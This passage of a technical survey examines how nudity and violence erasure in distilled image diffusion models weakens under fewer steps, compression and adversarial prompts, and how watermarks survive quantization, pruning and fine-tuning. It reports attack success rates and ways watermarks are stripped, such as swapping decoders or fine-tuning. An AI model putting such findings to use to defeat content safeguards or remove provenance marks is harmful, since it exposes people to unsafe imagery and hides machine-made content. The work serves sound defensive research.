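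### Fewer steps without distillation

Users can also speed up an ordinary model by running it for fewer steps, without changing its weights. Ziv and Sharif cut both teachers to 16 steps and repeated the nudity test. They did the same with a version of SD3.5 Large erased with ESD and a version of FLUX.1 [dev] erased with EraseAnything.

The rates rose in 14 of 16 comparisons. NudeNet's single-image rate for FLUX.1 [dev] rose from 25.6 to 28.1 percent without erasure and from 8.2 to 10.0 percent with erasure. The increases for SD3.5 Large were smaller, from 24.3 to 24.9 percent without erasure and from 8.2 to 8.6 percent with erasure, and could be due to chance. Two of SD-Checker's any-of-five rates fell, from 85.7 to 84.2 percent for FLUX without erasure and from 71.9 to 71.4 percent for SD3.5 with erasure. In a similar test on violence, three of four rates rose slightly and one fell slightly.

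In a further experiment, Ziv and Sharif generated images from one suggestive prompt, using the same 200 noise seeds at every step count, and measured each image's similarity to the word "nudity" in CLIP's embedding space. For FLUX.1 [dev], the average similarity rose from 0.239 at 50 steps to 0.261 at 8. For Turbo, it rose from 0.231 at 8 steps to 0.248 at 1. Using fewer steps can therefore raise the similarity even when the weights stay the same, although a single prompt isn't enough to tell how general the effect is.

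A possible reason for the extra nudity is that a fast model has little chance to remove something that appears early in generation. Gandikota and Bau (2025), in *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*, developed a way to display what the finished image would look like if the model kept following its current prediction. In one case, a cat's face appeared in the display partway through generation but was missing from the final picture. They also found that distilled models settle most of the composition in the first step, whereas the original model needs about 30 percent of its steps. No one has shown that this accounts for the extra nudity.

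A safety test should use the step counts that people will run in practice, because an erased model that passes at 50 steps may do worse at 16.

### How much weaker is the erasure?

Ziv and Sharif applied four erasure methods (ESD, EraseAnything, UCE and SPEED, a refinement of UCE) to the teachers and, separately, to the finished students. For each model, they searched for settings that removed the most unsafe content with the least loss of image quality. After every method, each student still had a higher single-image rate than its teacher. They conclude that acceleration makes unsafe concepts harder to erase.

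The final rate combines two things, however. If $r_0$ is a model's unsafe-generation rate before erasure and $r_1$ its rate afterwards, the relative reduction is

$$R = 1 - \frac{r_1}{r_0}$$

and the final rate is $r_0(1-R)$. A student can end up with a higher rate because it started higher, because the erasure removed a smaller share, or both. The following table gives the relative reductions, calculated from the rates that Ziv and Sharif report.

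| Method and detector | SD3.5 teacher | SD3.5 student | FLUX teacher | FLUX student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, NudeNet | 66% | 53% | 78% | 74% |
| ESD, SD-Checker | 28% | 14% | 47% | 35% |
| EraseAnything, NudeNet | 39% | 7% | 68% | 50% |
| EraseAnything, SD-Checker | 13% | 0% | 25% | 21% |
| UCE, NudeNet | 24% | 30% | 18% | 15% |
| UCE, SD-Checker | 14% | 13% | 7% | 6% |
| SPEED, NudeNet | 8% | 10% | 11% | 6% |
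| SPEED, SD-Checker | 5% | 4% | 2% | 3% |

EraseAnything lost the most effectiveness. On SD3.5 Turbo, it removed almost nothing but lowered image quality more than any other method. ESD also became less effective on SD3.5, where the NudeNet detection rate after erasure was 8.2 percent for the teacher and 15.0 percent for the student. If ESD had removed 66 percent from the student, as it did from the teacher, the student's rate would have been 10.9 percent. The student's higher starting rate therefore accounts for about 2.7 points of the 6.8-point gap, and weaker erasure accounts for about 4.1.

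For ESD on FLUX, most of the gap between teacher and student comes from the student's higher starting rate. The teacher ended at 5.7 percent and the student at 8.4 percent, but the student would have ended at 7.3 percent even if ESD had worked equally well on both. SD-Checker shows a larger loss of erasure on the same images, so the estimate of how well ESD worked depends on the detector.

UCE's results do not fit the general claim. Measured by NudeNet, it removed 30 percent from the SD3.5 student and 24 percent from the teacher, while SD-Checker showed about the same share removed from both. A rough calculation that treats the images as independent suggests that chance could explain both UCE's gain on SD3.5 and ESD's small loss on FLUX. UCE and SPEED removed little from any of the models, so their stability is no reason to prefer them.

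The claim that acceleration weakens erasure thus holds for the two methods that fine-tune the model, more clearly for SD3.5 Turbo than for the lightly distilled FLUX student. For the two closed-form methods, the students' higher rates after erasure come almost entirely from their higher rates before it. FLUX.1 [schnell] shows the same pattern, as far as it can be compared with FLUX.1 [dev]. As measured by NudeNet, ESD removed 24 percent of nudity from [schnell] and 78 percent from [dev], while UCE removed 22 percent and 18 percent.

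The absolute rate matters most to users of the finished model, while the relative reduction helps developers decide what to fix. A developer can change the distillation or its data if the starting rate is too high, but needs a different erasure method if the current one removes too little.

### When to erase

A developer who has both the teacher and the student can erase concepts in three ways. The first is to erase them from the teacher and then distil it, which requires a new distillation run whenever the list of erased concepts changes. The second is to erase them from the finished student, as in the comparisons above, which does not require the teacher. The third is to train an erasure adapter on the teacher and load it into the student, which works only if the two have the same architecture.

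Ziv and Sharif compared these options using EraseAnything, which produces an adapter. None produced a student as safe as the erased teacher, but transferring the teacher's adapter came closest for both FLUX and SD3.5. They tested erasure before distillation only on FLUX, because adversarial distillation of SD3.5 would have cost too much.

Gandikota and Bau's results with SDXL also show that an adapter can work in a model it was not trained on. They trained adapters that control age, smiles, art styles and other attributes on the original model, then loaded them into four distilled versions without further training. The adapters worked in all four, but their strength varied. The smile adapter changed a CLIP score by 19.7 percent in the original model, 33.5 percent in SDXL-Turbo and 14.0 percent in SDXL-Lightning. An erasure adapter may likewise become weaker or stronger after transfer, so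 a developer should test it in each distilled model and may need to adjust its scale.

The disappointing result for erasure before distillation is harder to explain. The FLUX student started from the erased teacher's weights and learned from predictions by the teacher and by a running copy of itself, so the training pictures were never direct targets. The filtering of those pictures may still have contributed. If few captions or pictures related to nudity remained, the student would get little practice reproducing the erased teacher's response to such prompts, and training on everything else could gradually change that response. Adding prompts that name the erased concept, with the erased teacher's predictions as targets, would test this explanation.

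Developers might also erase unwanted content during distillation. *Score Forgetting Distillation* (2024) does this for models that generate images by class. While training a one-step student, it replaces the teacher's guidance for the unwanted class with the teacher's guidance for a safe class.

Leonov, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Unlearning via Inverse Distillation*, do it for models that take no prompt, using examples of the unwanted images. Suppose that a share $\pi$ of the teacher's training data was unwanted. Their method mixes unwanted examples and the student's own images in the same proportions and trains the student until the mixture matches the teacher's distribution:

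$$\pi\,p_{\text{forget}} + (1-\pi)\,p_{\text{student}} = p_{\text{teacher}}$$

If one in ten pictures in the teacher's data shows the digit 7, the real 7s added to the mixture already make up that tenth, so the student can match the rest only by drawing no 7s. Leonov and colleagues made forgotten classes appear much less often among generated handwritten digits and small photographs, while preserving the quality of the other classes. Nudity would be much harder to remove from a large image model, because its share of the training data is unknown and it overlaps with ordinary pictures of people.

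### Why fine-tuning works less well on students

Ziv and Sharif found little sign that training for speed and training for erasure push the weights in opposite directions, which would be the simplest explanation. They compared the gradients of the SCFM loss and the ESD loss for the same adapter weights during the first eighth of distillation. A gradient gives the direction in which each weight should move to reduce a loss. The average cosine similarities between the two gradients were all within 0.016 of zero, on a scale where 1 means the directions agree, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means they are opposed.

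This result is evidence against a direct conflict between the two objectives, at least early in SCFM training. It is weaker evidence about Turbo, where erasure degraded most, because Turbo's adversarial distillation uses a different loss. The result also doesn't show that training on one objective leaves the other undisturbed over thousands of steps, because two unrelated directions in a space with millions of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular.

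**Sensitivity to small changes.** The next measurement asks how much a model's prediction moves when its weights change slightly. Ziv and Sharif added random changes $\Delta_i$ to the weights $\theta$ and recorded

$$\max_i \frac{\lVert v_{\theta+\Delta_i}(z,\varnothing,t) - v_\theta(z,\varnothing,t)\rVert}{\lVert \Delta_i\rVert}$$

where $v$ is the predicted velocity for a noisy latent $z$ at time $t$ with an empty prompt. They averaged this over 500 photographs with different amounts of added noise, then repeated the test with changes to the latent in place of the weights.

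Turbo was 2.3 times as sensitive to weight changes as its teacher, and FLUX.1 [schnell] was 4.4 times as sensitive as FLUX.1 [dev]. For changes to the latent, the ratios were 1.8 for Turbo and 4.8 for FLUX.1 [schnell]. FLUX SCFM was almost exactly as sensitive as its teacher to both kinds of change. The heavily distilled models were most sensitive near the start of generation, when the latent is mostly noise, whereas the full-step models showed the opposite trend. An erasure edit to a sensitive model can easily change more than it should, which makes the fine-tuning unstable.

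Rounding error resembles random weight changes, so these ratios are also relevant to quantized students. With the step sizes and typical weight used in the earlier rounding examples, the average rounding error is about 0.6 percent of a weight at 8 bits and 12 percent at 4 bits. Ziv and Sharif tested changes of 0.1 to 3 percent, a range that includes 8-bit rounding but not 4-bit, and FLUX.1 [schnell] remained more than four times as sensitive throughout. A quantized few-step model may therefore depart further from its full-precision version than a quantized teacher does, and an erasure that survives 4-bit rounding in the teacher might not survive it in the student. These are predictions, because neither the sensitivity test nor the erasure tests used quantized models.

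**A distorted concept direction.** ESD and EraseAnything both push the model away from a concept along the difference between its prompted and unprompted predictions:

$$\delta = v(z,c) - v(z,\varnothing)$$

An ordinary model learns to make both the prompted and unprompted predictions in the same training. Distillation that builds in guidance trains only the prompted prediction directly, so the difference between the two may no longer represent the concept well.

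Ziv and Sharif computed the direction $\delta$ for "nudity" on 1,000 noisy latents made from real photographs. Turbo's direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.30 with its teacher's and was 1.2 to 3.9 times as long, depending on the noise level. FLUX.1 [schnell]'s direction had a similarity of 0.07 with FLUX.1 [dev]'s and was 2 to 5 times as long. FLUX SCFM's direction was much closer to its teacher's, with a similarity of 0.64, and was 1.4 times as long.

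Small errors can badly distort the concept signal $\delta$ because it is a small difference between two large predictions. For FLUX.1 [dev] without added guidance, each prediction has a length of around 700, while $\delta$ has a length of only 17.8. If distillation shifts either prediction by a few percent in an unrelated direction, the shift can be larger than $\delta$ itself.

Ziv and Sharif identify built-in guidance as a main cause of the distortion. Their measurements support this for the length of $\delta$ but hardly for its direction. If training builds a guidance scale $\omega$ into the prompted prediction and leaves the unprompted one unchanged, then $\delta$ becomes $\omega$ times as long and keeps its direction. Raising the scale from 1 to 3.5 in FLUX.1 [dev] did make $\delta$ 3.6 times as long, and raising it from 1 to 5 in FLUX SCFM made it 4.8 times as long. But the higher scale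 in FLUX.1 [dev] barely brought the direction of $\delta$ closer to that in FLUX.1 [schnell], with the cosine similarity rising only from 0.055 to 0.068. Something else, perhaps the untrained change in the unprompted prediction, must account for most of the rotation.

The extra length may not be harmful. Ziv and Sharif tried to remove it by running EraseAnything's training at a guidance scale of 1, which is possible only in models that take the scale as an input. Erasure got worse, with NudeNet's rate rising from 8.2 to 13.8 percent for FLUX.1 [dev] and from 16.3 to 26.3 percent for FLUX SCFM, and image quality did not improve. A longer $\delta$ strengthens the edit, so the rotation and the greater sensitivity are more likely causes of the problem. Ziv and Sharif present the measurements as a diagnosis, not a full causal account.

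### DICE, an erasure method for few-step models

Ziv and Sharif used this diagnosis to design DICE, which erases a concept from a finished student without access to its teacher. DICE trains an adapter on the attention layers for 100 steps, which takes about five minutes on one data-centre graphics processor. It minimizes a sum of three losses:

$$L_{\text{ESD}} + a\,L_{\text{attention}} + b\,L_{\text{keep}}$$

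The numbers $a$ and $b$ set how much the last two count. The first is the ESD loss. The second, taken from EraseAnything, penalizes attention to the unwanted word and doesn't depend on the distorted direction $\delta$. The third keeps the edited student close to a frozen copy of itself:

$$L_{\text{keep}} = \lVert v_\theta(z,c,t) - v_{\theta^*}(z,c,t)\rVert^2$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the student's weights before erasure. Other methods preserve quality with the ordinary flow-matching loss, but a few-step model no longer satisfies that loss exactly, so training would immediately start pulling it away from its few-step sampling path. DICE's preservation loss starts at zero and grows only as erasure changes the model's predictions.

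In the published formula, $c$ is the erased concept in all three losses, so the third loss also acts as a brake on the erasure. A short calculation shows how strong the brake is. With the usual ESD strength of 1, the first loss alone would move the prediction by $-2\delta$. Adding the third reduces the ideal shift to

$$-\frac{2}{1+b}\,\delta$$

At $b = 1$, the prompted prediction would equal the unprompted one. A smaller $b$ pushes it past the unprompted prediction, as ESD intends, and a larger $b$ leaves some of the concept's influence.

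DICE also changes the latents used in training. ESD takes them from the student's own generation steps. Most of these latents are close to pure noise, where the student is most sensitive and the concept direction is least reliable. DICE instead has the frozen student generate a finished picture of the concept, then linearly interpolates between that picture and noise, with the noise level drawn uniformly from the whole range.

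The table compares DICE with ESD on single images from the 1,000 explicit prompts.

| Student | NudeNet, unprotected | NudeNet, ESD | NudeNet, DICE | SD-Checker, unprotected | SD-Checker, ESD | SD-Checker, DICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Turbo | 32.3% | 15.0% | 3.2% | 66.5% | 56.9% | 43.1% |
| FLUX.1 [schnell] | 23.5% | 17.9% | 4.6% | 56.2% | 47.1% | 26.9% |
| FLUX SCFM | 32.8% | 8.4% | 5.3% | 70.7% | 46.3% | 42.2% |

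DICE cut the number of images that NudeNet flagged as unsafe by 81 to 90 percent, and both students were safer than their ESD-erased teachers. Image quality fell only slightly at four steps, with a human-preference score dropping from 0.287 to 0.283 for Turbo and by less for the other two. At one step, Turbo's score fell more, from 0.255 to 0.243.

SD-Checker gives a less favourable result. It still flagged 43 percent of Turbo's images after DICE, compared with 39 percent for the ESD-erased teacher, and 42 percent of FLUX SCFM's, compared with 33 percent. The detectors may measure different things, since NudeNet counts only exposed body parts, while SD-Checker might also respond to suggestive pictures. Ziv and Sharif did not have people label the images. Leng and colleagues had people label 400 images covering five kinds of unsafe content and found that SD-Checker agreed with the labels only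 59 percent of the time, although it might do better on a test limited to nudity.

Repeated attempts also produce nudity fairly often. NudeNet flagged at least one of five images for 12 percent of prompts with Turbo, 17 percent with FLUX.1 [schnell] and 19 percent with FLUX SCFM.

Both changes contributed to these results. When Ziv and Sharif put the ordinary flow-matching loss back, NudeNet's rate for Turbo rose from 3.2 to 12.5 percent. Taking the latents from the student's own steps lowered the rate to 2.7 percent, but it visibly damaged the pictures and reduced the preference score to 0.265. On FLUX SCFM, the same change cut the rate to 1.3 percent but again made the pictures much worse.

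DICE's main weakness is adversarial prompting. Ring-A-Bell, which builds its prompts with the text encoder, produced nudity 12 percent of the time with Turbo, 22 percent with FLUX SCFM and 32 percent with FLUX.1 [schnell]. UnlearnDiffAtk, which uses the model's weights, succeeded 27, 50 and 46 percent of the time on the same models. These rates were the lowest of any method tested, but an attacker who can download the weights would still often succeed. A third attack, which trains an adapter to bring the concept back, had little effect. Ziv and Sharif suggest it failed for the same reasons erasure fails on few-step models.

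DICE also reduced violence less than nudity. On violent prompts, a classifier flagged 22 percent of Turbo's images, down from 56 percent, and 38 percent of FLUX SCFM's, down from 60 percent. On the milder I2P prompts, ESD worked about as well as DICE for FLUX SCFM. DICE has not been tested against quantization or unrelated fine-tuning, either of which could happen after an open model is released.

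### Distillation into smaller networks

A student with fewer weights raises a different problem, because its training often includes real pictures as well as the teacher's predictions. In *BK-SDM*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2023) removed blocks from Stable Diffusion's denoiser, cutting the full model from 1.04 billion weights to between 0.50 and 0.76 billion. They then trained the smaller network on 220,000 captioned pictures from the web. The three training losses, which Shirkavand and colleagues later used to retrain pruned models, combine ordinary denoising of real pictures with imitation of the teacher.

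Kim and colleagues started from unprotected models, so their results don't show what happens to an erased concept, but the training losses suggest an answer. Suppose the teacher has an erased concept, but some of the training pictures show it and have captions that name it. The denoising loss then trains the student to draw the concept, while the loss on the teacher's output trains it to match a teacher that doesn't draw it. If these two losses have equal weight, as in BK-SDM, and we leave out the loss on intermediate results, the student's best prediction is the average of the two targets.

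In the earlier numerical example, the original model predicted 0.5 with the concept as the prompt and 0.2 without a prompt, and ESD lowered the prompted prediction to −0.1. If training on real pictures moves the student's prediction towards 0.5 and the erased teacher moves it towards −0.1 with equal weight, the student learns 0.2. This equals the original prediction without a prompt, so the prompt has no effect and the concept is only barely suppressed. A UCE edit that replaces the concept with an empty prompt gives the teacher a prediction of 0.2, so the student learns 0.35 and regains half of the concept's influence. Matching the teacher's intermediate results would strengthen the erasure in the student, while giving the real pictures more weight would weaken it.

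Even a small number of training images might restore erased concepts during distillation. *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) reports on a model from which MACE had erased ten celebrities. The celebrities returned in 16 percent of cases after fine-tuning on only 50 samples for 1,000 steps, and in 12 percent after 20 steps on 250 samples. These tests trained adapters on a full-size model without a teacher to constrain them, so distillation could restore less.

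Removing every picture of the concept, along with its caption, avoids the direct conflict, but the student then never sees how the erased teacher responds to the concept's name. If the student starts from the erased teacher's weights, it will probably keep the erasure, though nothing in its training reinforces it. If it starts from the original model's weights, as a developer might do to save time, it could have the concept from the start.

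The safest data would therefore include the concept's name but take every target from the erased teacher. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) provides some evidence for this from language models. It used unlearned models to teach randomly initialized students. In one experiment, half of the training text was in Korean, which the teachers had unlearned. In another, the text covered all the arithmetic operations, including those the teachers had unlearned. The students still lacked the unlearned abilities and, when retrained on them, regained them more slowly than their teachers did. Text about an unlearned subject apparently does no harm when the student learns the teacher's response to it rather than the text itself. Starting from random weights also kept the students from inheriting any knowledge hidden in the teachers' weights, but doing this with a large image model would take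 far more compute than reusing the teacher's weights.

The choice of training target also matters a lot in a full-size image model. In *Towards Safe Self-Distillation of Internet-Scale Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023) trained Stable Diffusion to avoid nudity by matching its prediction for that concept to the prediction it makes without a prompt. The share of nude images fell from 74.2 to 1.7 percent on prompts that paired the word "body" with the name of a country. The network kept its size and speed, so this did not test compression, but the same kind of target could be used in training a smaller student.

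A developer who needs varied pictures for distillation can generate them with the erased teacher. Some adversarial distillation methods already train on the teacher's images, mainly to improve quality. With an erased teacher, this would keep most pictures of the concept out of the training data while leaving its name in the prompts. Any pictures of the concept that the teacher still produces would end up in the data, so the developer should run a detector over the generated pictures before training on them.

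## Watermarks after quantization, pruning and distillation

Output watermarks have the best record of any safeguard under quantization and pruning. A 2023 watermark in the decoder and a 2026 watermark in the denoiser both stayed readable after quantization to 4 bits. Distillation is less predictable, because a student model acquires a watermark only if its training passes the signal on. A watermark is most easily lost when someone replaces the component that produces it, for example with a faster decoder or sampler.

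### Marks on pictures and marks on models

An output watermark appears in every picture a model generates. The detector needs only the picture, so a website can use it to recognize machine-made images. Some laws now require developers to make this possible. An ownership mark lets a developer prove that someone else's model is a copy of their own. It doesn't have to appear in ordinary pictures, so an ownership mark that survives compression doesn't help anyone recognize the compressed model's output.

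Nagai, Uchida and colleagues (2018), in *Digital Watermarking for Deep Neural Networks*, stored a 256-bit ownership mark in one layer of an image classifier. To read bit $j$, the owner multiplies the layer's averaged weights $w_i$ by secret random numbers $X_{ji}$ and looks at the sign of the sum:

$$b_j = 1 \;\text{ if }\; \sum_i X_{ji}\,w_i \ge 0, \;\text{ otherwise }\; 0$$

During training, an extra loss pushes each sum to the correct side of zero. Pruning the smallest 65 percent of the layer's weights caused no errors in the watermark, and pruning 80 percent caused two wrong bits out of 256. Small weights contribute little to the sums, so removing them first does little harm.

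Other ownership marks appear only in response to a secret input. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Intellectual Property Protection of Diffusion Models via the Watermark Diffusion Process*, trained a diffusion model to draw a particular icon of an apple when someone blends a trigger image into its noisy input. The model's ordinary pictures contain no trace of the mark. Peng and colleagues conclude that the mark withstands quantization, but they tested only a conversion of the weights from 32 to 16 bits. This test has the same weakness as the 16-bit test of concept erasure.

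### Where the signal is made

In *The Stable Signature*, Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) build an output watermark into the decoder. They first train an extractor, a network that can read 48 hidden bits from a picture even after cropping or JPEG compression. They then fine-tune the decoder for 100 steps with two losses. One trains it to produce pictures from which the extractor reads a chosen message, and the other keeps those pictures close to the original decoder's. The fine-tuning takes about a minute on one graphics processor.

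The decoder adds the mark to whatever latent it receives. Fernandez and colleagues read 98 or 99 percent of the bits correctly whether the latents came from text prompts, image editing or upscaling. The mark should therefore survive the small changes that quantizing the denoiser makes to the latents.

Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *AquaLoRA*, chose the denoiser instead, because anyone who has the model's files can replace a marked decoder with a clean one. Replacing the denoiser would mean giving up the model itself. They train a small network to turn a secret message into a pattern $\Delta z$ in the latent, then train an adapter for the denoiser to minimize

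$$\big\lVert \epsilon_\theta\big(a(z_0+\Delta z)+b\,\epsilon,\;c\big)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}\big(a z_0+b\,\epsilon,\;c\big)\big\rVert^2$$

Here $z_0$ is a clean latent, $\epsilon$ is random noise, $c$ is the prompt, and $a$ and $b$ set the proportions of picture and noise. The original denoiser, with weights $\theta^*$, receives a noisy latent without the pattern. The marked denoiser, with weights $\theta$, receives the same latent with the pattern and is trained to predict the same noise. It learns to treat the pattern as part of the picture and leave it in place. The developer then merges the adapter into the denoiser's weights, so rounding those weights can affect the watermark.

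Tree-Ring, an earlier method that Feng and colleagues discuss, writes a pattern into the starting noise, and the detector recovers that pattern from the finished picture. The model's weights don't contain this mark, so a compressed copy doesn't carry it. Running that copy in other software, which draws ordinary random noise, produces unmarked pictures.

A separate program can also watermark an image after the model generates it. The first release of Stable Diffusion included such a program, but Fernandez and colleagues point out that a user could disable it by commenting out one line of code. Compressing the model doesn't change the program, but people who share compressed weights don't have to include it.

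### How many bits the detector needs

The usual measure of a watermark is bit accuracy, the share of hidden bits that the detector reads correctly. To determine whether a picture is marked, the detector counts how many of the bits it reads match the developer's message. An unmarked picture scores about 50 percent because its bits match only by chance.

Fernandez and colleagues use a threshold of 41 matches for a 48-bit message. If each bit from an unmarked picture is an independent coin toss, the chance of reaching that threshold by luck is

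$$\sum_{k=41}^{48}\binom{48}{k}\,2^{-48}\approx 3.1\times 10^{-7}$$

or about 3 in 10 million. A threshold of 40 would raise the rate to about 17 in 10 million, so 41 is the lowest threshold that keeps false positives below one in a million.

A marked picture can therefore still be detected with seven bits wrong. At 95 percent accuracy, the detector finds about 46 matching bits on average, well above the threshold. The table repeats this calculation for other accuracies, again treating the bits as independent.

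| Bit accuracy | Average matches out of 48 | Marked pictures that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 47.5 | almost 100% |
| 95% | 45.6 | 99.8% |
| 90% | 43.2 | 90% |
| 85% | 40.8 | 57% |
| 80% | 38.4 | 23% |

Watermark detection hardly changes as accuracy falls from 99 to 95 percent, but it collapses between 90 and 80 percent. A small loss of accuracy from compression therefore matters much more if the watermark starts near 90 percent than if it starts near 99.

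Errors cluster in certain pictures. Fernandez and colleagues found that very uniform images, such as those with plain backgrounds, are harder to mark. *Beyond Semantic Prompts*, a later comparison by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), shows this clustering. After blurring, JPEG compression and similar edits, Stable Signature's accuracy averaged 80 percent, yet 52 percent of the pictures still passed, more than twice the share in the table. AquaLoRA averaged 90 percent, but only 77 percent of its pictures passed. Anyone testing a compressed model should measure the share of pictures that pass as well as the average accuracy.

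Tracing a picture to one of many users requires a closer match than detecting the watermark. If 1,000 users each have a copy with a different message, the detector has 1,000 chances to match by luck, so Fernandez and colleagues raise the threshold to 44. At 95 percent accuracy, only about 91 percent of marked pictures would reach it. Compression can therefore weaken tracing before it noticeably affects detection.

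### Tests with quantized and pruned models

Fernandez and colleagues compressed only the decoder. To quantize it, they rounded each weight to the nearest available value between the smallest and largest weights in its matrix, which is one of the crudest ways to quantize a network. Bit accuracy stayed at 99 percent at both 8 and 4 bits. It was still 99 percent after they pruned the 30 percent of weights with the smallest magnitude, and 95 percent after they pruned 60 percent.

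Pruning and quantization badly degraded the images before they did much damage to the watermark. Fernandez and colleagues measured image quality by PSNR, a pixel-by-pixel comparison that is higher when two pictures are closer. Pruning brought bit accuracy below 98 percent only when PSNR had fallen below 20 decibels, a typical error of more than 10 percent of the full brightness range. The decoder with 60 percent of its weights pruned was already past that point. By the calculation above, nearly all its pictures would pass the detector, but few people would want them. For quantization, the corresponding PSNR was 25 decibels, a typical error of about 6 percent.

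Shi and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about a compressed denoiser. Their system is meant for a company that sells image generation online. The company adds 12 special words to each customer's prompt, and each word encodes four bits of a 48-bit message that identifies the customer. The denoiser learns in training to turn these words into a hidden pattern.

They tested the marked model in seven number formats, from 32-bit floating point down to INT4. Even at INT4, bit accuracy stayed above 98 percent and nearly every picture passed the 41-match threshold. They also set the smallest weights in each layer to zero, and detection remained near perfect until more than 70 percent were zeroed. The uncompressed system scored slightly lower than INT4 in their main comparison, at 97.9 percent, probably because the two tests used different pictures, so the difference is no reason to think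 that rounding helps.

The pruning result is harder to use because Shi and colleagues report only watermark scores for the pruned models. A denoiser that has lost 70 percent of its weights would probably need retraining before anyone used it, and retraining could also damage the watermark. The INT4 result is more practical, but it applies mainly to a company that compresses its own model and still controls the prompts. If the model were openly released, a user could leave the special words out of the prompt. The system's modified decoder would then produce a black image, but the user might avoid this by installing the standard decoder.

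The compression tests for both systems read the watermark from unedited pictures, which made the task easier. Pictures on the internet have often been cropped, resized and saved as JPEGs. If compressing the model reduces a watermark's tolerance for errors, the loss may show only after such edits. Stable Signature has less tolerance to spare than its 99 percent accuracy suggests, since nearly half its pictures failed after the edits in Shi and colleagues' comparison, even without model compression. A useful experiment would apply the same edits to pictures from the original and the compressed model, then compare how many pass.

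Not every output watermark survives pruning. In *Wide Flat Minimum Watermarking for Robust Ownership Verification of GANs*, Fei, Xia and colleagues (2023) tested three 100-bit watermarks in StyleGAN2, a face generator. StyleGAN2 is a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older kind of model that produces an image in one pass. Pruning 20 percent of its weights raised FID from about 5 to about 10. The accuracy of one earlier watermark fell from 99.9 to 60 percent and that of another fell from 85 to 80 percent, while the accuracy of their own watermark did not change.

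The mark that fell to 60 percent had nearly perfect accuracy before pruning, so a high score on the original model doesn't guarantee a robust watermark. At 60 percent accuracy, a 100-bit message gives about 60 matching bits, far short of the 74 needed to keep false positives near one in a million. Image quality was worse than before pruning, but still far better than the level at which Stable Signature began to fail.

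Fei and colleagues also quantized their models, but they rounded weights to a set number of decimal places, not bits. Their mark in StyleGAN2 remained almost perfect even when every weight was rounded to a whole number. This is impressive for StyleGAN2, whose weights can be large, but it doesn't translate into a bit width for other models. In StarGAN v2, which edits faces, their mark had no clear advantage over earlier marks under quantization or pruning.

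### Why a watermark can survive rounding

A watermark can survive partly because its training continues after the detector has started to read the message correctly. In Stable Signature, the extractor outputs one number per bit, and the sign of that number gives the bit. For a correct bit with output $m$, the training loss is

$$\ln\big(1+e^{-|m|}\big)$$

An output of 0.1 already has the right sign, but its loss is 0.64, compared with 0.05 for an output of 3. Training therefore keeps pushing correct outputs away from zero, which creates a margin. If compression lowers both outputs by 1, the detector still reads the same bit from the output of 3, but the output of 0.1 becomes negative and its bit flips.

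The size of the edit does not explain Stable Signature's result. The learning rate rises to 0.0001 and then falls over 100 steps, so by the rule of thumb used earlier for ESD, few weights can move by more than about 0.005 in total. That is half a quantization step at 4 bits in the running example, and no larger than the edits made by concept erasure. The edit must work through many weights acting together, and rounding tends to preserve their combined effect on average.

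Compression methods also try to preserve a model's normal outputs, which carry the watermark. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) offer this explanation for language model watermarks in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*. Unlearning and concept erasure are different because their effects appear only when a prompt concerns the removed material. When a quantizer tunes its rounding on everyday captions, every example includes the watermark, but there may be none that involve the erased concept.

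This can't be the whole explanation, because Fernandez and colleagues rounded each weight without looking at any outputs, and their watermark still survived. A simple account based on margins in the detector's outputs also has trouble explaining why the StyleGAN2 watermark was damaged, since its developers trained it with the same kind of message loss. A margin helps only if a change to the weights causes a small change in the detector's outputs.

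Fei and colleagues train for that directly. At each step, they make $k$ copies of the generator, add different random noise $\delta_i$ to the weights of each, and require the watermark to be readable from all of them. The update to the weights $\theta$ is

$$\theta' = \theta-\frac{\alpha}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{mark}}(\theta+\delta_i)-\beta\,\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{image}}(\theta)$$

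where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much the watermark and the picture quality count. They use four noisy copies. Training settles in a region where the watermark loss stays low even if the weights change somewhat, which they call a wide flat minimum.

For every model except StyleGAN2, the noise changes each weight by up to 0.03. In the running example, 4-bit rounding changes a weight by at most 0.005, so training would have prepared the watermark for much larger changes. Fei and colleagues add the noise only when computing the watermark loss, so ordinary image training is unchanged. A developer could try the same technique for concept erasure by requiring the erasure to hold in several noisy copies of the denoiser. That would resemble Khan and Sohel's training with simulated rounding, but would not depend on one number format.

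### Watermarks in open-weight language models

Gloaguen and colleagues ran a broader set of tests on Llama 2 7B. Chatbot services usually watermark text by adjusting each word choice as the model writes. A person who downloads the weights can skip that adjustment, so the researchers studied watermarks that developers train or write into the weights.

KGW and KTH normally use a secret key to bias the choice of words. In the versions tested here, the model had learned to imitate the biased text and produced it unaided. GaussMark adds random noise to one of the model's weight matrices, and the detector checks whether a text fits that noise. The table shows how many of 100 passages the detector recognized when it wrongly flagged 5 percent of unmarked text.

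| Change to the model | KGW | KTH | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 81% | 99% |
| 8 bits (INT8) | 99% | 76% | 96% |
| 4 bits (NF4) | 98% | 77% | 97% |
| Half the weights pruned (Wanda) | 100% | 79% | 97% |
| Blended with 10% of the original model | 98% | 52% | 97% |
| Blended with 50% of the original model | 50% | 15% | 68% |
| Fine-tuned on web text for 500 steps | 35% | 9% | 48% |

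With 100 passages, a difference of a few points could be chance, so the table does not clearly show that quantization or pruning weakened any watermark. Fine-tuning all the weights for 500 steps removed most of the signal from each one. Fine-tuning through a small adapter did less damage, leaving KGW at 76 percent and GaussMark at 86 percent, but KTH fell to 14 percent.

Blending in 10 percent of the original weights should undo about 10 percent of the edit that created the watermark, and this cut detection of KTH from 81 to 52 percent. After rounding to 4 bits, detection was still 77 percent, so rounding must have preserved more than nine tenths of the edit's effect, even if many individual weights returned to their old rounded values. This fits the earlier argument that rounding preserves an edit on average, but the comparison is approximate because blending and rounding disturb a model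 in different ways.

GaussMark's edit is also large. Its noise has a standard deviation of 0.018, while Mishra and Mehreen found that unlearning changed the average weight in the same language model by only 0.00003. A change of 0.018 is nearly two 4-bit steps in the running example, so much of it should survive when each weight is rounded separately.

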